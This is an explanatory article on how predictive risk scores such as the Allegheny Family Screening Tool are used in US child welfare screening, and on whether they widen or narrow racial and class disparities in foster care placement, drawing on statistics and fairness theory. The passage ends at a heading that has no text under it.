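# Predictive risk models in child welfare and racial and class disparities in foster care placement

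## How children enter foster care and where risk scores are used

In child protection, a predictive risk model is a statistical model that uses administrative records to score a child's or family's chance of a later event, such as the child's removal from home. *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children* (Eiermann, 2024) reports that child protection services in 20 US states have used such models since 2013. The score usually goes to a worker deciding whether to investigate a family, or what to do about a family already under investigation.

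Black children enter foster care at almost twice the rate of white children, and most investigations begin with an allegation of neglect, which overlaps with poverty. Critics expect predictive risk scores to carry past bias against Black and poor families into new decisions. Defenders reply that workers already treat families unequally without a score, and that a score can narrow the gap. Much of the argument is about foster care, but workers use the best-known score, in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, several decisions before any child leaves home.

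### From a phone call to a court order

States set child protection policy in the US, with federal funding and under federal standards, and county agencies handle much of the daily work. The process starts with a referral, a report to the agency alleging child abuse or neglect. Some referrals come from mandated reporters, professionals such as teachers and doctors who must by law report their suspicions. Others come from relatives, neighbours or anonymous callers. US agencies received an estimated 4.365 million referrals in the fiscal year that ended in September 2024, or 59.3 for every 1,000 children, according to Child Welfare Monitor's *Child Maltreatment 2024 did abuse and neglect really decline* (2026), a blog post analysing the latest federal report. The total is an estimate because a few states cannot count the referrals they turn away.

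Next, a hotline worker called a screener decides whether to send the referral to an investigator (screen it in) or close it (screen it out). Nobody from the agency has visited the family yet, so the screener relies on the caller's account and any records the agency has on the people named. Agencies screen out referrals that do not describe abuse or neglect, contain too little information to act on, or belong with another service. They screened in 47.1 percent of referrals in 2024, down from 57.6 percent in 2017.

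In Pennsylvania, state staff sort child welfare referrals before the county sees them (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan 2026, *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*). They label a referral "Child Protective Services" if it alleges abuse as the statute defines it, and the county must investigate all of these. They label the rest "General Protective Services", and most of these allege neglect. County screeners decide whether to investigate them, subject to a supervisor's approval. The study covers 93,650 Allegheny County referrals made between 2010 and 2019. Of these, 85 percent were General Protective Services referrals, and screeners sent 44 percent of those to investigation.

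An investigator then visits the home, talks to teachers and relatives, and may collect medical records. Pennsylvania allows 60 days for this. In most states the investigator ends by recording whether maltreatment occurred, a finding called substantiation. Some families instead get an "alternative response," in which the agency assesses the family and offers services without making a finding. Agencies substantiated maltreatment for 532,228 children in 2024, which was 15.8 percent of the children who received an investigation or an alternative response.

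Substantiation is an unreliable measure of what happened to a child. State rates in 2024 ranged from 1.2 per 1,000 children in New Jersey to 15.4 in Maine, which Child Welfare Monitor attributes largely to differences in definitions, standards of proof and earlier screening. The same post cites research in which a hotline report alone predicted later reports almost as well as a substantiated report did. Federal maltreatment data exclude Pennsylvania's General Protective Services referrals. The state received 176,496 of these in 2024, compared with 41,070 Child Protective Services reports, so national statistics miss most of the referrals over which Pennsylvania screeners have any discretion.

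During or after the investigation, the investigator and a supervisor decide whether to open a case. An open case can mean regular visits from a social worker, or services such as treatment, which may be voluntary or compulsory. Removing a child from home and placing them in foster care requires a court order, which the agency can seek at any point once the investigation starts. In Allegheny, 5.4 percent of discretionary referrals were followed by a child leaving home within three months. Among the discretionary referrals that screeners sent to investigation, the figure was 9.2 percent.

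In the United States, 175,008 children entered foster care in fiscal year 2025, down from 216,450 in 2020, according to preliminary figures from *The AFCARS Dashboard*, the federal Children's Bureau's foster care count. Foster care includes living with relatives or family friends, as 43 percent of the children who entered in 2025 did. Of the children who left care that year, 46 percent returned to their families and 26 percent were adopted.

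### Racial gaps at each step

A disparity is a difference between groups in the rate of a decision or outcome, whatever its cause. The national disparity in referrals is unknown. Rittenhouse and colleagues had no state or national figures on referrals by race, but their data from Allegheny County give some idea of it. Black people make up 13.5 percent of the county's population, and about half of referrals involve a Black child. These figures somewhat overstate the gap because one is a share of all residents and the other is a share of referrals, and because a referral is classed as Black if it involves even one Black child.

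National figures are available from the investigation stage onwards. *What kind of “poverty” predicts CPS contact* quotes estimates that 53 percent of Black children, 32 percent of Latino children and 28 percent of white children have contact with child protection at some point in childhood. *FAM7.A Child maltreatment*, a federal statistical table that runs to 2022, gives official substantiation rates by race. The best lifetime figures for removal come from *Cumulative risks of foster care placement for U.S. children* (Doyle, Emanuel and Eyzaguirre, 2026), which followed children born between 2000 and 2002 through federal records up to age 18 and found that 5.0 percent of them spent time in foster care.

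| Measure | Black children | White children | Ratio | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact with child protection by age 18 | 53% | 28% | 1.9 | *What kind of “poverty” predicts CPS contact* |
| Substantiated maltreatment per 1,000 children, 2022 | 12.1 | 6.6 | 1.8 | *FAM7.A Child maltreatment* |
| Entries to foster care per 1,000 children, fiscal year 2025 | 3.87 | 2.04 | 1.9 | Children's Bureau |
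| Ever in foster care by age 18, born 2000–2002 | 10.0% | 3.9% | 2.6 | Doyle and colleagues |

The last two rows can both be correct because one covers every child who entered care in a single recent year, including children who had been in care before, while the other covers only first placements over two decades. The table shows that a gap of nearly two to one already exists by the time of investigation. It does not reliably show at which step the gap opens, because the rows cover different years and different children.

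Native American children are at higher risk of entering foster care than Black children. They entered care at a rate of 6.81 per 1,000 in 2025, and 12.0 percent of those born in 2000–2002 entered at some point in childhood. Hispanic children, at 1.74 per 1,000, entered slightly less often than white children. Risk also varies widely by state. Doyle and colleagues estimate a Black child's lifetime risk of placement at 4.4 percent in Virginia and 28.4 percent in West Virginia, though their estimates for small groups in single states are rough. They also warn that caseworkers, rather than families, usually record a child's race. In Michigan, investigators recorded 9 percent of children who called themselves Black, and 8 percent of those who called themselves white, under another category or none. Errors of this kind tend to hide disparities.

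All of these risks have been falling. An older, often-quoted estimate is that 37.4 percent of US children face an investigation before they turn 18. *Cumulative Risks of Child Welfare System Involvement in the United States, 2016-2023* (Youngmin Yi and colleagues, 2026) puts the risk of investigation at 32.2 percent, of confirmed maltreatment at 9.0 percent and of foster care at 3.6 percent. The decline began before the Covid-19 pandemic and sped up in 2020. Native American and Black children still faced the highest risks in 2023.

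Comparing Doyle's 5.0 percent with the 3.6 percent from Yi and colleagues understates the fall, because the two figures come from different methods. Yi and colleagues used a synthetic cohort, which adds up the placement rates at each age in one year as if a single child had lived through them all. Doyle and colleagues tried the same method on the rates of 2000–2002 and got 5.8 percent, well above what children born in those years went on to experience. Measured the same way, the figure therefore fell from 5.8 percent to 3.6 percent.

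### Poverty, neglect and removal

*Lifetime rates and types of subsequent child protection system contact* defines neglect generally as a failure to provide minimally adequate food, clothing, housing, medical care or supervision, to the point of actual or imminent harm. Nearly all of these cost money. Of the maltreatment victims whom agencies identified in 2024, 65.4 percent were neglected and 15.7 percent were physically abused, according to the Child Welfare League of America's fact sheet *The Nation's Children* (2026).

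Agencies recorded neglect as a circumstance of removal for 55 percent of the children who entered foster care in 2025, a caretaker's drug use for 29 percent, physical abuse for 13 percent, inadequate housing for 10 percent and homelessness for 4 percent. Because agencies can record several circumstances for one child, these figures don't show how many children were removed because of inadequate housing or homelessness alone and how many had a parent whose addiction had also led to the loss of the family's home.

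There is disagreement about why poor families are so heavily represented. One explanation is that poverty harms children. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite evidence that poverty is strongly correlated with maltreatment and is at least partly a cause of it. *Equity Concerns and Recommendations to Support Fair Practices*, a 2025 brief from the Network for Public Health Law, offers another explanation, which is that families who depend on public services meet more mandated reporters. The brief also argues that vague state laws let agencies mistake poverty for neglect. Some states have acted on this second view. Texas, for instance, narrowed its definition of neglect to require "blatant disregard" by the parent together with harm or immediate danger. Child Welfare Monitor regards much of this as ideology and worries that agencies will miss children in danger. The two explanations can both be true,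 and the national counts don't distinguish between them.

Studies disagree about whether poverty explains the racial gap. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite several in which the disparities in referral, substantiation and placement shrank, and sometimes reversed, once researchers controlled for income or a proxy for it. The Network for Public Health Law cites research in which Black and Indigenous families had more contact with the system than white families of similar means. Income is hard to measure in child welfare files, so conflicting results are unsurprising. As recently as 2023, Wulczyn, Zhou and colleagues wrote in *Race, Poverty, and Foster Care Placement in the United States* that researchers had not studied the link between race, poverty and placement extensively. Even before risk models are considered, there is less evidence on class than on race. The printed summary of the federal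 foster care data, for example, gives entry rates by race and by age but not by family income.

### How the Allegheny score works

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) produces a score from 1 to 20 that hotline screeners in Allegheny County have used since August 2016. Rittenhouse and colleagues call it the first automated predictive risk model to aid decisions in child protection.

Before the AFST, screeners relied on their own judgement. They could search the county's Data Warehouse, which links each person's records across several public systems, but they had little guidance on how to use what they found, and the county could not tell whether they had searched it. Screeners also did not learn what happened to the families they had screened in or out.

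To build such a model, analysts take past referrals whose outcomes are known. For each child, they gather the information that was on file at the time of the call, then fit a formula that weights each item by how well it helps predict the outcome. When a new referral arrives, software pulls the same items from the records and applies the weights. The AFST uses the records of everyone named in the referral: the alleged victim, other children, parents, other household members and the alleged perpetrator. The items cover earlier referrals and child protection history, dealings with the courts, the jail and other county systems, and the child's birth record. Allegheny County says there are hundreds of items. Race is not one of them. The new allegation, including what the caller said about it, is left for the screener to weigh.

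A model's target outcome is the event it predicts. For the AFST, this is a court-ordered removal from home within two years if the screener sends the referral to investigation. An agency and a judge decide on removal. It serves as a proxy for serious harm to the child, which the records seldom capture directly, and much of the argument over whether the score is fair is about how good a proxy it is.

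The model produces one score for each child in the home, and the screener sees only the highest. If a call concerns a family with three children who score 6, 9 and 15, the screener sees 15, even if the caller was worried about the child who scored 6. All else equal, a larger family is more likely to get a high score. This is relevant to race because referrals of Black children in Allegheny tend to involve more children, and more young children, than referrals of white children.

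Two rules determine what the screener sees. Under the high-risk protocol, which applies when the score is above 17 and at least one child is 16 or younger, the screener sees a notice instead of the number. The referral goes to investigation by default, and a supervisor must approve any decision to close it. Under the low-risk protocol, which applies when the score is below 11 and no child is under 12, the notice recommends closing the referral, but the screener can send the family to investigation without special approval. The county has changed these cut-offs over time. The low-risk protocol covered only about 4 percent of referrals at first, so it could have little effect on the overall rate. In all other cases, the screener sees the number and decides with no default. A decision that departs from the score or the default is called an override.

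The AFST can influence decisions only on General Protective Services referrals. It also scores abuse referrals, but the county must investigate those regardless of the score. Inadequate physical care appears in 29 percent of the referrals the tool can influence and 3 percent of those it cannot. Inadequate housing or homelessness appears in 11 percent and 1 percent, respectively, and physical maltreatment in 9 percent and 64 percent. Any effect of the score, good or bad, therefore falls mainly on allegations of neglect, the kind most closely tied to poverty.

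Investigators and caseworkers never see the score. They work in regional offices, away from the hotline, and have little contact with screeners. The AFST can therefore affect foster care only indirectly, by changing which families investigators visit. If it leads screeners to refer more children in real danger for investigation and fewer of the others, removals may change as a result.

Allegheny County has revised the AFST model several times. It dates the second version to December 2018, while Rittenhouse and colleagues date the change to November. The second version's weights came from LASSO, a form of regression that shrinks the weights of weak predictors and drops many of those predictors. The county made another update in January 2019, when the data available to the model changed. Version 3 came into use in July 2019 and was still the latest in May 2026, when the *Journal of Policy Analysis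 and Management* accepted Rittenhouse and colleagues' paper. Scores from the different versions correlate strongly, but most published work on the AFST concerns its first years, and findings about the 2016 model may not hold in every detail for the version screeners use now.

### Other scores and older checklists

Hotline teams in Colorado counties have also worked with risk scores. A score can reach them without a protocol, as information the worker is free to ignore. Allegheny's intervention is different because it includes a default, which changes what happens when the worker does nothing and means that one of the two choices takes more effort than the other.

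Other agencies use the score after the investigation has begun. The most widely used tool of this type is Eckerd Rapid Safety Feedback. According to Eiermann, it estimates the chance that a child will be the subject of another maltreatment finding within 12 months and flags every child above 50 percent. After a flag, the caseworker commonly reviews the information from the home visits again in depth, and a supervisor reads the file independently. The two may then confer before deciding on a finding and a plan. The Severe Harm Predictive Model works similarly but predicts physical or sexual abuse over 18 months.

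A hotline score affects which families are investigated, but not the investigator's judgement. A score used during the investigation can influence the finding of maltreatment, a step much closer to removal, but it cannot affect families whose referrals the hotline has already closed. The tools also predict different outcomes. Allegheny's model predicts removal, while Eckerd's predicts another encounter with the agency over maltreatment. Because of these differences, a result from one type of tool is weak evidence about the other.

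Both types developed from the risk-assessment form, on which a worker answers set questions about a family and adds up the points. Some forms use questions that experts agree are important, while others, called actuarial, use the questions that best predicted outcomes in past cases. *A Human-Centered Review of the Algorithms* (Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues, 2020) examined 50 publications on such tools and found that 30 relied on psychometric scales, which are standard questionnaires about a person's needs and risks. Regression models became more common after 1995, when the federal government began to pay for states' electronic case-management systems. Machine learning was used as early as 1986, in a program to help with placement decisions, but was then rare until about 2015.

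The mathematics has changed less than these labels suggest, since LASSO is still a form of regression. The practical difference is who supplies the inputs. A worker who fills in a form makes a judgement with each answer, and can adjust the answers to reach a total that seems right. An automated model draws its inputs from existing files, so the worker has less influence over the score, but the score also omits anything the files do not contain. Saxena and colleagues warn that both kinds of tool tend to do poorly on cases of severe abuse, because these cases are statistical outliers and regression models fit typical cases best.

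### Unwarranted disparity and the comparison that counts

Children in different groups may face different levels of danger at home, so a gap in removals does not by itself show unfair treatment. Economists have therefore adopted a narrower measure called unwarranted disparity, which is a difference in how two groups are treated when their children face the same potential for future maltreatment.

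Suppose an agency receives referrals for 100 Black and 100 white children, and 30 of the Black children and 20 of the white children would be maltreated if they stayed at home. If the agency removes half of the endangered children in each group and no others, it takes 15 Black children and 10 white children. None of this five-percentage-point disparity is unwarranted. If it instead removes 18 of the 30 endangered Black children and 8 of the 20 endangered white children, their chances of removal are 60 percent and 40 percent, and that 20-point difference is unwarranted.

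The agency could bring the unwarranted disparity to zero by removing 12 of the endangered white children instead of 8, or 12 of the endangered Black children instead of 18. The first option puts 30 children in foster care. The second puts 20 in foster care and leaves ten more in homes where they will come to harm. A statement that a tool "reduced disparities" could describe either option, so it matters which group's rate changed. Such gaps occur in practice. In a study summarised in NBER's *Racial Disparities in Foster Care Placement*, agencies placed 12 percent of Black children and 6 percent of white children among those who would have faced further maltreatment at home.

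Unwarranted disparity is also much harder to measure than disparity. Once a child enters foster care, nobody can observe what would have happened at home, so researchers have to estimate it from the children who stayed. Every figure for unwarranted disparity therefore depends on assumptions that a count of removals does not require.

With either measure, the policy question is whether algorithms worsen disparities relative to the human-only systems they replace, as Rittenhouse and colleagues put it. An agency that gives up its score relies on the judgment of its screeners and investigators, which is not free of bias. A score could rate Black families higher on average and still narrow the gap, if workers without it treated those families even more harshly. A score that passes every statistical test of fairness could widen the gap if workers followed it for some families and overrode it for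 others. Sceptics cited by the Network for Public Health Law doubt that the power to override offers much protection, since staff may defer to a biased result anyway. To measure a score's effect on the gap, researchers have to compare the decisions workers make with and without it, and follow the same families as far as the court order.

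## Why a risk score could widen or narrow disparities in theory

A risk score can widen a racial or class gap if it rates one group's children as higher risk than another's when both face the same danger, and workers act on the difference. Even a score with this flaw may treat families more equally than workers do on their own. The flaw can have several causes, and an agency that corrects one may leave the others in place.

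### Training on past removals

The developers of a Colorado county's tool, which is closely related to Allegheny's, also chose to predict removal within two years. Grimon and Mills (2026) explain in *Better Together?* that although agencies have some discretion over removal, it is one of the firmer signs of severe concern in their files.

The first version of the AFST also included a model that predicted whether someone would report the child again. *Potential Biased Outcomes on Child Welfare and Racial Minorities in New Zealand* (Barmomanesh and Miranda-Soberanis, 2023) reports that this model gave high scores to children in custody disputes, where the agency gets repeated calls about the same issue. It also over-represented Black children because the referral data were already biased. The second version predicted only removal, which is probably a less biased target because it needs a judge's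 approval, whereas anyone can make a referral. But officials still decide on removals, and they may remove children more readily from some families than from others.

In a hypothetical example, two groups of 1,000 children face the same danger, but the agency has in the past removed children more readily from group A than from group B, whether or not they had been seriously harmed.

| Invented example | Group A | Group B |
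|---|---|---|
| Children | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Seriously harmed | 100 (10%) | 100 (10%) |
| Harmed children removed | 80 of 100 (80%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |
| Unharmed children removed | 90 of 900 (10%) | 45 of 900 (5%) |
| All children removed | 170 (17%) | 105 (10.5%) |

Suppose developers train a model on these removals, and its inputs contain no useful information except which group a child belongs to. The model will estimate the risk at 17 percent for group A and 10.5 percent for group B, although the two groups have equal need. These are correct predictions of removal, and more data would not change them. An agency that checked the scores against later removals would find them accurate for both groups, as long as its practices had not changed.

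Needless removals account for only part of the gap. Of the 65 extra removals in group A, 45 were of unharmed children. The other 20 were of harmed children, and the agency left their counterparts in group B at home. In group B, the agency removed 45 unharmed children and missed 40 harmed ones. The group's score is close to the true rate of harm only because these mistakes nearly cancel out.

*An Economic Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness* (Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) splits any gap in average predictions between groups into three parts: a difference in the true outcome, a difference in how far the recorded outcome departs from the true one, and a difference in the model's estimation error. In the example, the true outcome and the estimation error don't differ between the groups. The recorded outcome overstates harm by 7 points in group A and 0.5 points in group B, which accounts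 for the whole gap of 6.5 points. A real agency can't calculate these parts because it doesn't know the true rate of harm in either group.

Similar problems have arisen with real systems. One algorithm, which affected the care of millions of American patients, was supposed to direct the sickest to extra help but predicted their medical costs. Because Black patients had less access to care, they cost less than equally sick white patients, and fewer of them got the help. In child welfare, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, describe an audit by their organisation, Eticas, of a national risk model in Latin America. The developers tested five possible targets and chose entry to a protection programme that separates children from their families because the model could predict it best, though it was not the closest to the violations of children's rights that the system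 was meant to find.

### Families who leave more records

The political scientist Virginia Eubanks made the best-known argument about class in *Automating Inequality* (2018), which discusses the Allegheny tool at length. Public agencies keep records on people who use public services, so a parent who gets drug treatment through the county leaves a record, while a parent who pays a private clinic usually does not. If past treatment predicts removal, the model will raise the first parent's score and not the second's, even if their addictions are equally severe. Eubanks called this poverty profiling. The gap in the records can also hide danger to children in better-off families.

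Extra information about poor families can make their risk scores less accurate when the model predicts a proxy for the outcome of interest. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) show how this can happen in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, where their main example is arrest as a proxy for crime. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person has probably committed fewer offences, since each one was more likely to lead to arrest, and is less likely to offend again if the neighbourhood itself has little effect on crime. But this person is also more likely to be caught. A model that predicts arrests and includes the neighbourhood therefore gives the higher score to the person less likely to commit a crime. Leaving the neighbourhood out makes the model worse at predicting arrests but better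 at predicting crime.

The same reasoning could apply to families. If a family that depends on public services meets more mandated reporters, it will receive more referrals for the same behaviour than a family that has less contact with them. When the two have equal numbers of past referrals, the first has probably done less to prompt them, yet it is more likely to face another referral, and perhaps a removal. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues found a comparable effect in the medical data. When they dropped past spending and demographic details, the model identified more high-need patients and more Black patients, regardless of how many places the programme had.

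This result depends on the input being only weakly linked to the true outcome. If poverty itself puts children in danger, as some maltreatment research suggests, a record that tracks poverty may improve predictions of harm as well as of removal. For the same reason, a score that rises with poverty does not by itself prove Eubanks's point. Galdon Clavell and Magaard call the Latin American model a "poverty detector" because predicted risk increased as parents' education and municipal income fell. That pattern would appear if the model penalised poverty, but also if poor children were in more danger.

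Their audit also suggests that the problem is that some groups have more records than others, and these are not always the poorer groups. Foreign children were less likely than citizens to get a high score, and the auditors suspect that the data under-represented migrants because many of them had no national identification number. Saxena, Moon and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis of Casenotes* that the risks easiest to count are characteristics of individual clients, so a score leaves out risks that the system creates for families.

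The unequal coverage predates the score, since Allegheny's screeners could already search the same records. But the score uses those records for every referral, whether or not the screener would have searched them.

### Leaving race out of the model

The AFST does not use race as an input, but other inputs can carry much of the same information. Postcodes are correlated with race where neighbourhoods are segregated, as are criminal records where policing is unequal. Barmomanesh and Miranda-Soberanis therefore consider leaving race out ineffective on its own. *Calculated Risks* (Washington, 2026) identifies zip code, use of services and case history as stand-ins for race in the model New York City's child welfare agency uses. The study draws on documents and interviews with 12 Black parents, so it can show how these inputs might carry racial information but not how much they change the scores.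 In the Latin American audit, indigenous children received higher predicted risks than other children even though the developers had deliberately left out indigenous status.

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) use a test that corresponds to unwarranted disparity, in which an algorithm discriminates if its inputs differ systematically between groups for people with the same potential outcomes. If equally endangered Black and white children have different numbers of past referrals, a model that relies on referrals will score them differently. If their records are similar, the model will give them similar scores, even if one group has a higher average score because it contains more endangered children.

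Some economists think leaving race out of a model can make matters worse. In *Algorithmic Fairness*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) found that including race could improve both equity and efficiency in an example from college admissions. This might happen partly because the same record can mean different things in different groups. If neighbours report group A over trivial matters, a past referral is weaker evidence of danger in group A than in group B, but a model without race has to give it the same weight in both.

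But this argument holds only if the outcome the model is trained to predict is a trustworthy measure. In the invented example, adding race would just make it easier for the model to reproduce the biased figures of 17 and 10.5 percent.

### Outcomes seen only for investigated families

If a screener closes a referral, the agency may never find out whether the child was in danger, so models often rely on the outcomes of families whom workers chose to investigate. Rambachan and Roth (2019) show in *Bias In, Bias Out?* that when such choices are biased against a group, the resulting score can favor that group.

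In another hypothetical case, two groups each have 100 referrals, 20 of which involve a child in danger, and nothing in the files helps to identify those 20. Screeners are prejudiced against the first group and investigate all 100 of its referrals, finding 20 children in danger. They investigate only the 40 referrals from the second group that sound worst on the phone, and find 16. A model trained on the investigated families will put the risk at 20 percent for the first group and 40 percent for the second. The screeners' prejudice lowers the first group's score because it brings so many safe families into the data.

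Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal, and prove that it occurs when decision-makers hold one group to a different standard, know things that the files omit, and record the outcome without bias. Their example is police searches for contraband. If the model instead predicts the decision to search, or counts everyone the police did not search as innocent, greater prejudice against a group raises its scores. They tested this on data from New York's stop-and-frisk programme by deleting searches to imitate officers with different degrees of bias. As the simulated bias grew, a model that predicted finding contraband ranked fewer Black pedestrians in the riskier half, and a model that predicted a search ranked more of them there.

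The Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) predicts removal among referrals that screeners send to investigation, so prejudice may affect its scores in two opposite ways. Prejudiced hotline screeners could lower Black families' scores by sending more of their low-risk cases to investigation. Prejudice among investigators and judges would raise those scores, because the tool predicts their decisions. The theory doesn't determine which effect is larger.

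### Feedback into later scores

Scores can also affect the records used to calculate later scores. If a high score leads to an investigation, the agency will have a record of it even when the investigator finds nothing wrong. The next time someone calls about the family, that record may raise the score. Scores can also affect later ones more slowly, when developers retrain the model on removals that would not have happened without the investigations it prompted. In the Latin American system, children with a relative who had passed through the child protection agency were almost nine times as likely as others to get a high-risk prediction. The auditors accept that this may partly reflect real danger within families, but warn that it also lets one contact with the agency lead to more.

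Simulations of predictive policing suggest that a program that is relatively fair at first can become more biased over time. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) found that PredPol, a program that directs patrols to places where it predicts crime, was generally the fairest of those compared for Baltimore, but that its bias between neighbourhoods grew quickly in most scenarios. In child protection, an investigation normally requires someone to call first, which should slow any similar growth in bias.

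Feedback can occur without a model, because screeners who read old files can also treat a past investigation as a warning sign. It can also help families. If a score leads screeners to close referrals they would otherwise have sent to investigation, those families will have shorter records the next time someone reports them.

### How a biased score can narrow a gap

Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2021), in *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*, set out a model of a decision-maker who starts with a belief about two groups and revises it on seeing a prediction. In their simplest case, when the prediction takes account of group membership, the gap that remains is a weighted average:

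gap with the score = (1 − w) × worker's own gap + w × score's gap

Here w is the weight the worker gives the score, from 0 to 1. It rises with the amount of data behind the prediction and with the worker's uncertainty about their own view. Gillis and colleagues assume that the data record the true outcome, but the same arithmetic holds for a biased target if workers treat the score as a prediction of the true outcome.

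The score in the invented example narrows the gap between groups A and B if the gap in workers' own estimates is larger than the score's, and widens it if theirs is smaller. The score puts the risk at 17 percent for group A and 10.5 percent for group B, a gap of 6.5 points at equal need. Suppose that workers without the score would put it at 25 and 10 percent, a gap of 15 points. If they give the score half the weight, their estimates become 21 and 10.25 percent, and the gap falls to 10.75 points. Even if they followed the score completely, a gap of 6.5 points would remain. Now suppose that workers without the score would put the risk at 12 and 10 percent, a gap of 2 points. If they give the same score half the weight, their estimates become 14.5 and 10.25 percent, and the gap grows to 4.25 points.

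Grimon and Mills argue that in child protection, a tool trained on probably biased data and used by possibly biased workers can still reduce disparities. They cite Gillis and colleagues and Rambachan and Roth. The work by Gillis and colleagues is more relevant to this claim, because Rambachan and Roth study whether past bias gets into the score, and they find that it does when the model predicts an official's decision.

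Gillis and colleagues show that when a risk score leaves out race, workers may revise their view of risk in general but have no reason to revise their belief about the difference between racial groups. In their simplest case, the gap between the groups in workers' judgments does not change. A score without race may still help if workers were misreading something else in the file, such as an old referral, more often for one group.

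Gillis and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 1,241 people guessed how well others had done on a maths test, using average scores for similar test-takers. When the averages combined men and women, participants predicted that men would do better, although women had in fact done better. When the averages were separated by sex, the gap in predictions was indistinguishable from zero. In a preliminary analysis, the researchers attributed the mistake to a misunderstanding of how education relates to maths scores for each sex. Without the separate averages, participants predicted about the same scores for men and women of similar age and education, and the separate averages increased the difference. The experiment supports the general idea, but a small online task with a correct answer is very different from screening calls to a child welfare hotline.

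A default based on the score may limit the effect of a screener's prejudice in a way that an advisory score can't. If the default is to investigate every referral above a certain score, families with the same score get the same starting decision, whatever the screener believes about their race. Allegheny's high-risk protocol works roughly this way. But a default also increases the effect of any bias in the score, and supervisors could reintroduce unequal treatment through the exceptions they approve.

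Another option is to keep the biased score and correct for the bias afterwards. *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms* (Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) describes a public body that cares about equity. It trains the most accurate model it can, even on biased data, and then sets different cut-offs for different groups. In the invented example, an agency could treat a 17 percent score in group A like a 10.5 percent score in group B. The agency would have to know how biased its target was and be willing to apply different cut-offs by race. Allegheny applies the same cut-offs to everyone.

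The same paper contains the strongest theoretical claim in favour of algorithms, that they reduce discrimination compared with having humans make every decision. The proof concerns private employers whose data, training procedure and decision rule a regulator can inspect. It also assumes that people with the same recorded characteristics are equally productive on average, whatever their group. Child protection agencies meet few of these conditions. Much of the information that matters to them comes from the caller and never enters the score, and workers can override the result.

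### Why the fairness measures conflict

People who agree about the data can still disagree about whether a score is fair, because they may use different tests of fairness. One common test is calibration, which requires a given score to correspond to the same observed rate of the target outcome in every group. Another is equal error rates, which requires the model to wrongly flag the same share of families without the outcome in each group, and to miss the same share of families with it. When the outcome is more common in one group than in another, no realistic score can pass both tests.

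Suppose the outcome occurs in 20 percent of one group and 10 percent of another. A calibrated score must average 20 percent in the first group and 10 percent in the second. Suppose also that families who go on to have the outcome get an average score of a in both groups, and that all other families get an average score of b in both groups. Then 0.2a + 0.8b = 0.2, and 0.1a + 0.9b = 0.1. The only solution is a = 1 and b = 0, which requires a model that never makes a mistake. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved the general version of this result.

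Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derives a related identity for scores with a cut-off, above which the agency flags a family as high-risk:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

- p is the base rate, the share of families in the group who have the target outcome.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged families who have the outcome.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of families with the outcome whom the model fails to flag.
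- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of families without the outcome whom the model flags.

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different values of p, their FPRs must differ unless every flag is correct. The next example uses invented numbers, with a PPV of 0.5 and an FNR of 0.4 in both groups.

| Per 1,000 families (invented) | Base rate 20% | Base rate 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Have the outcome | 200 | 100 |
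| Have the outcome and are flagged | 120 | 60 |
| Do not have the outcome but are flagged | 120 | 60 |
| Do not have the outcome, in total | 800 | 900 |
| False positive rate | 120/800 = 15% | 60/900 = 6.7% |

Half of flagged families in each group have the outcome, so a flag means the same thing in both. Yet a family without the outcome is more than twice as likely to be flagged if it belongs to the first group. To lower the first group's false positive rate to 6.7 percent without missing more cases, the model would need a PPV of about 69 percent in that group, and a flag would then indicate a higher chance of the outcome there than in the second group. Equal PPV, which Chouldechova calls predictive parity, differs slightly from calibration, because a calibrated score can have unequal PPVs at a given cut-off if the two groups' scores are spread differently above it.

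These measures became prominent in a dispute over COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at *ProPublica* called it biased because Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be labelled high-risk. Its developer, Northpointe, replied that the score satisfied predictive parity, and other critics of the investigation pointed out that it was calibrated. These claims could all be true because the two groups reoffended at different rates: 51 percent of the Black defendants in the data, compared with 39 percent of the white defendants. The same choice between measures arises in child welfare, where a critic can point to the families wrongly flagged and a defender can reply that a score of 18 indicates the same risk in every group.

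But both measures depend on which outcome the score predicts. In the first invented example, the base rates for removal are 17 and 10.5 percent only because the agency treated the groups differently. Using those rates to defend unequal error rates would excuse them with the agency's own past bias. The base rates for serious harm are both 10 percent, so a score that predicted serious harm could in principle pass both tests. How much of the conflict is unavoidable in a real agency therefore depends on how much of the difference in removals reflects a difference in danger.

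### What theory leaves to evidence

Theory alone can't determine whether a particular risk score will widen or narrow racial disparities in foster care placement. That depends on how unequally workers treat families with equal need when they don't have the score, how unequally the score rates those families, and how closely workers follow it. Workers may also follow the score more closely for one group than for another, which a simple weighted average of the workers' disparity and the score's disparity ignores. The same reasoning applies to class disparities.

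A hotline score can narrow the racial gap in investigations without narrowing the gap in foster care. Suppose a score leads screeners to close 100 referrals of Black families that they would otherwise have sent to investigation. If none of those investigations would have ended in a removal, the gap in investigations will narrow and the gap in foster care will stay the same. If ten would have ended in a removal, up to ten families will keep their children at home. Whether that is good for the children depends on how much danger they were in.

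## How consistent and how biased caseworkers are without a score

A score can narrow a gap only if it treats families more equally than workers do without it. Workers may disagree about the same family, which researchers call noise, or they may lean against the same group, which is bias. Noise is unfair to individual families but doesn't necessarily create a racial gap, because a Black family is as likely as a white one to get a lenient worker. Bias does create a gap and is harder to measure.

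### Agreement on the same case

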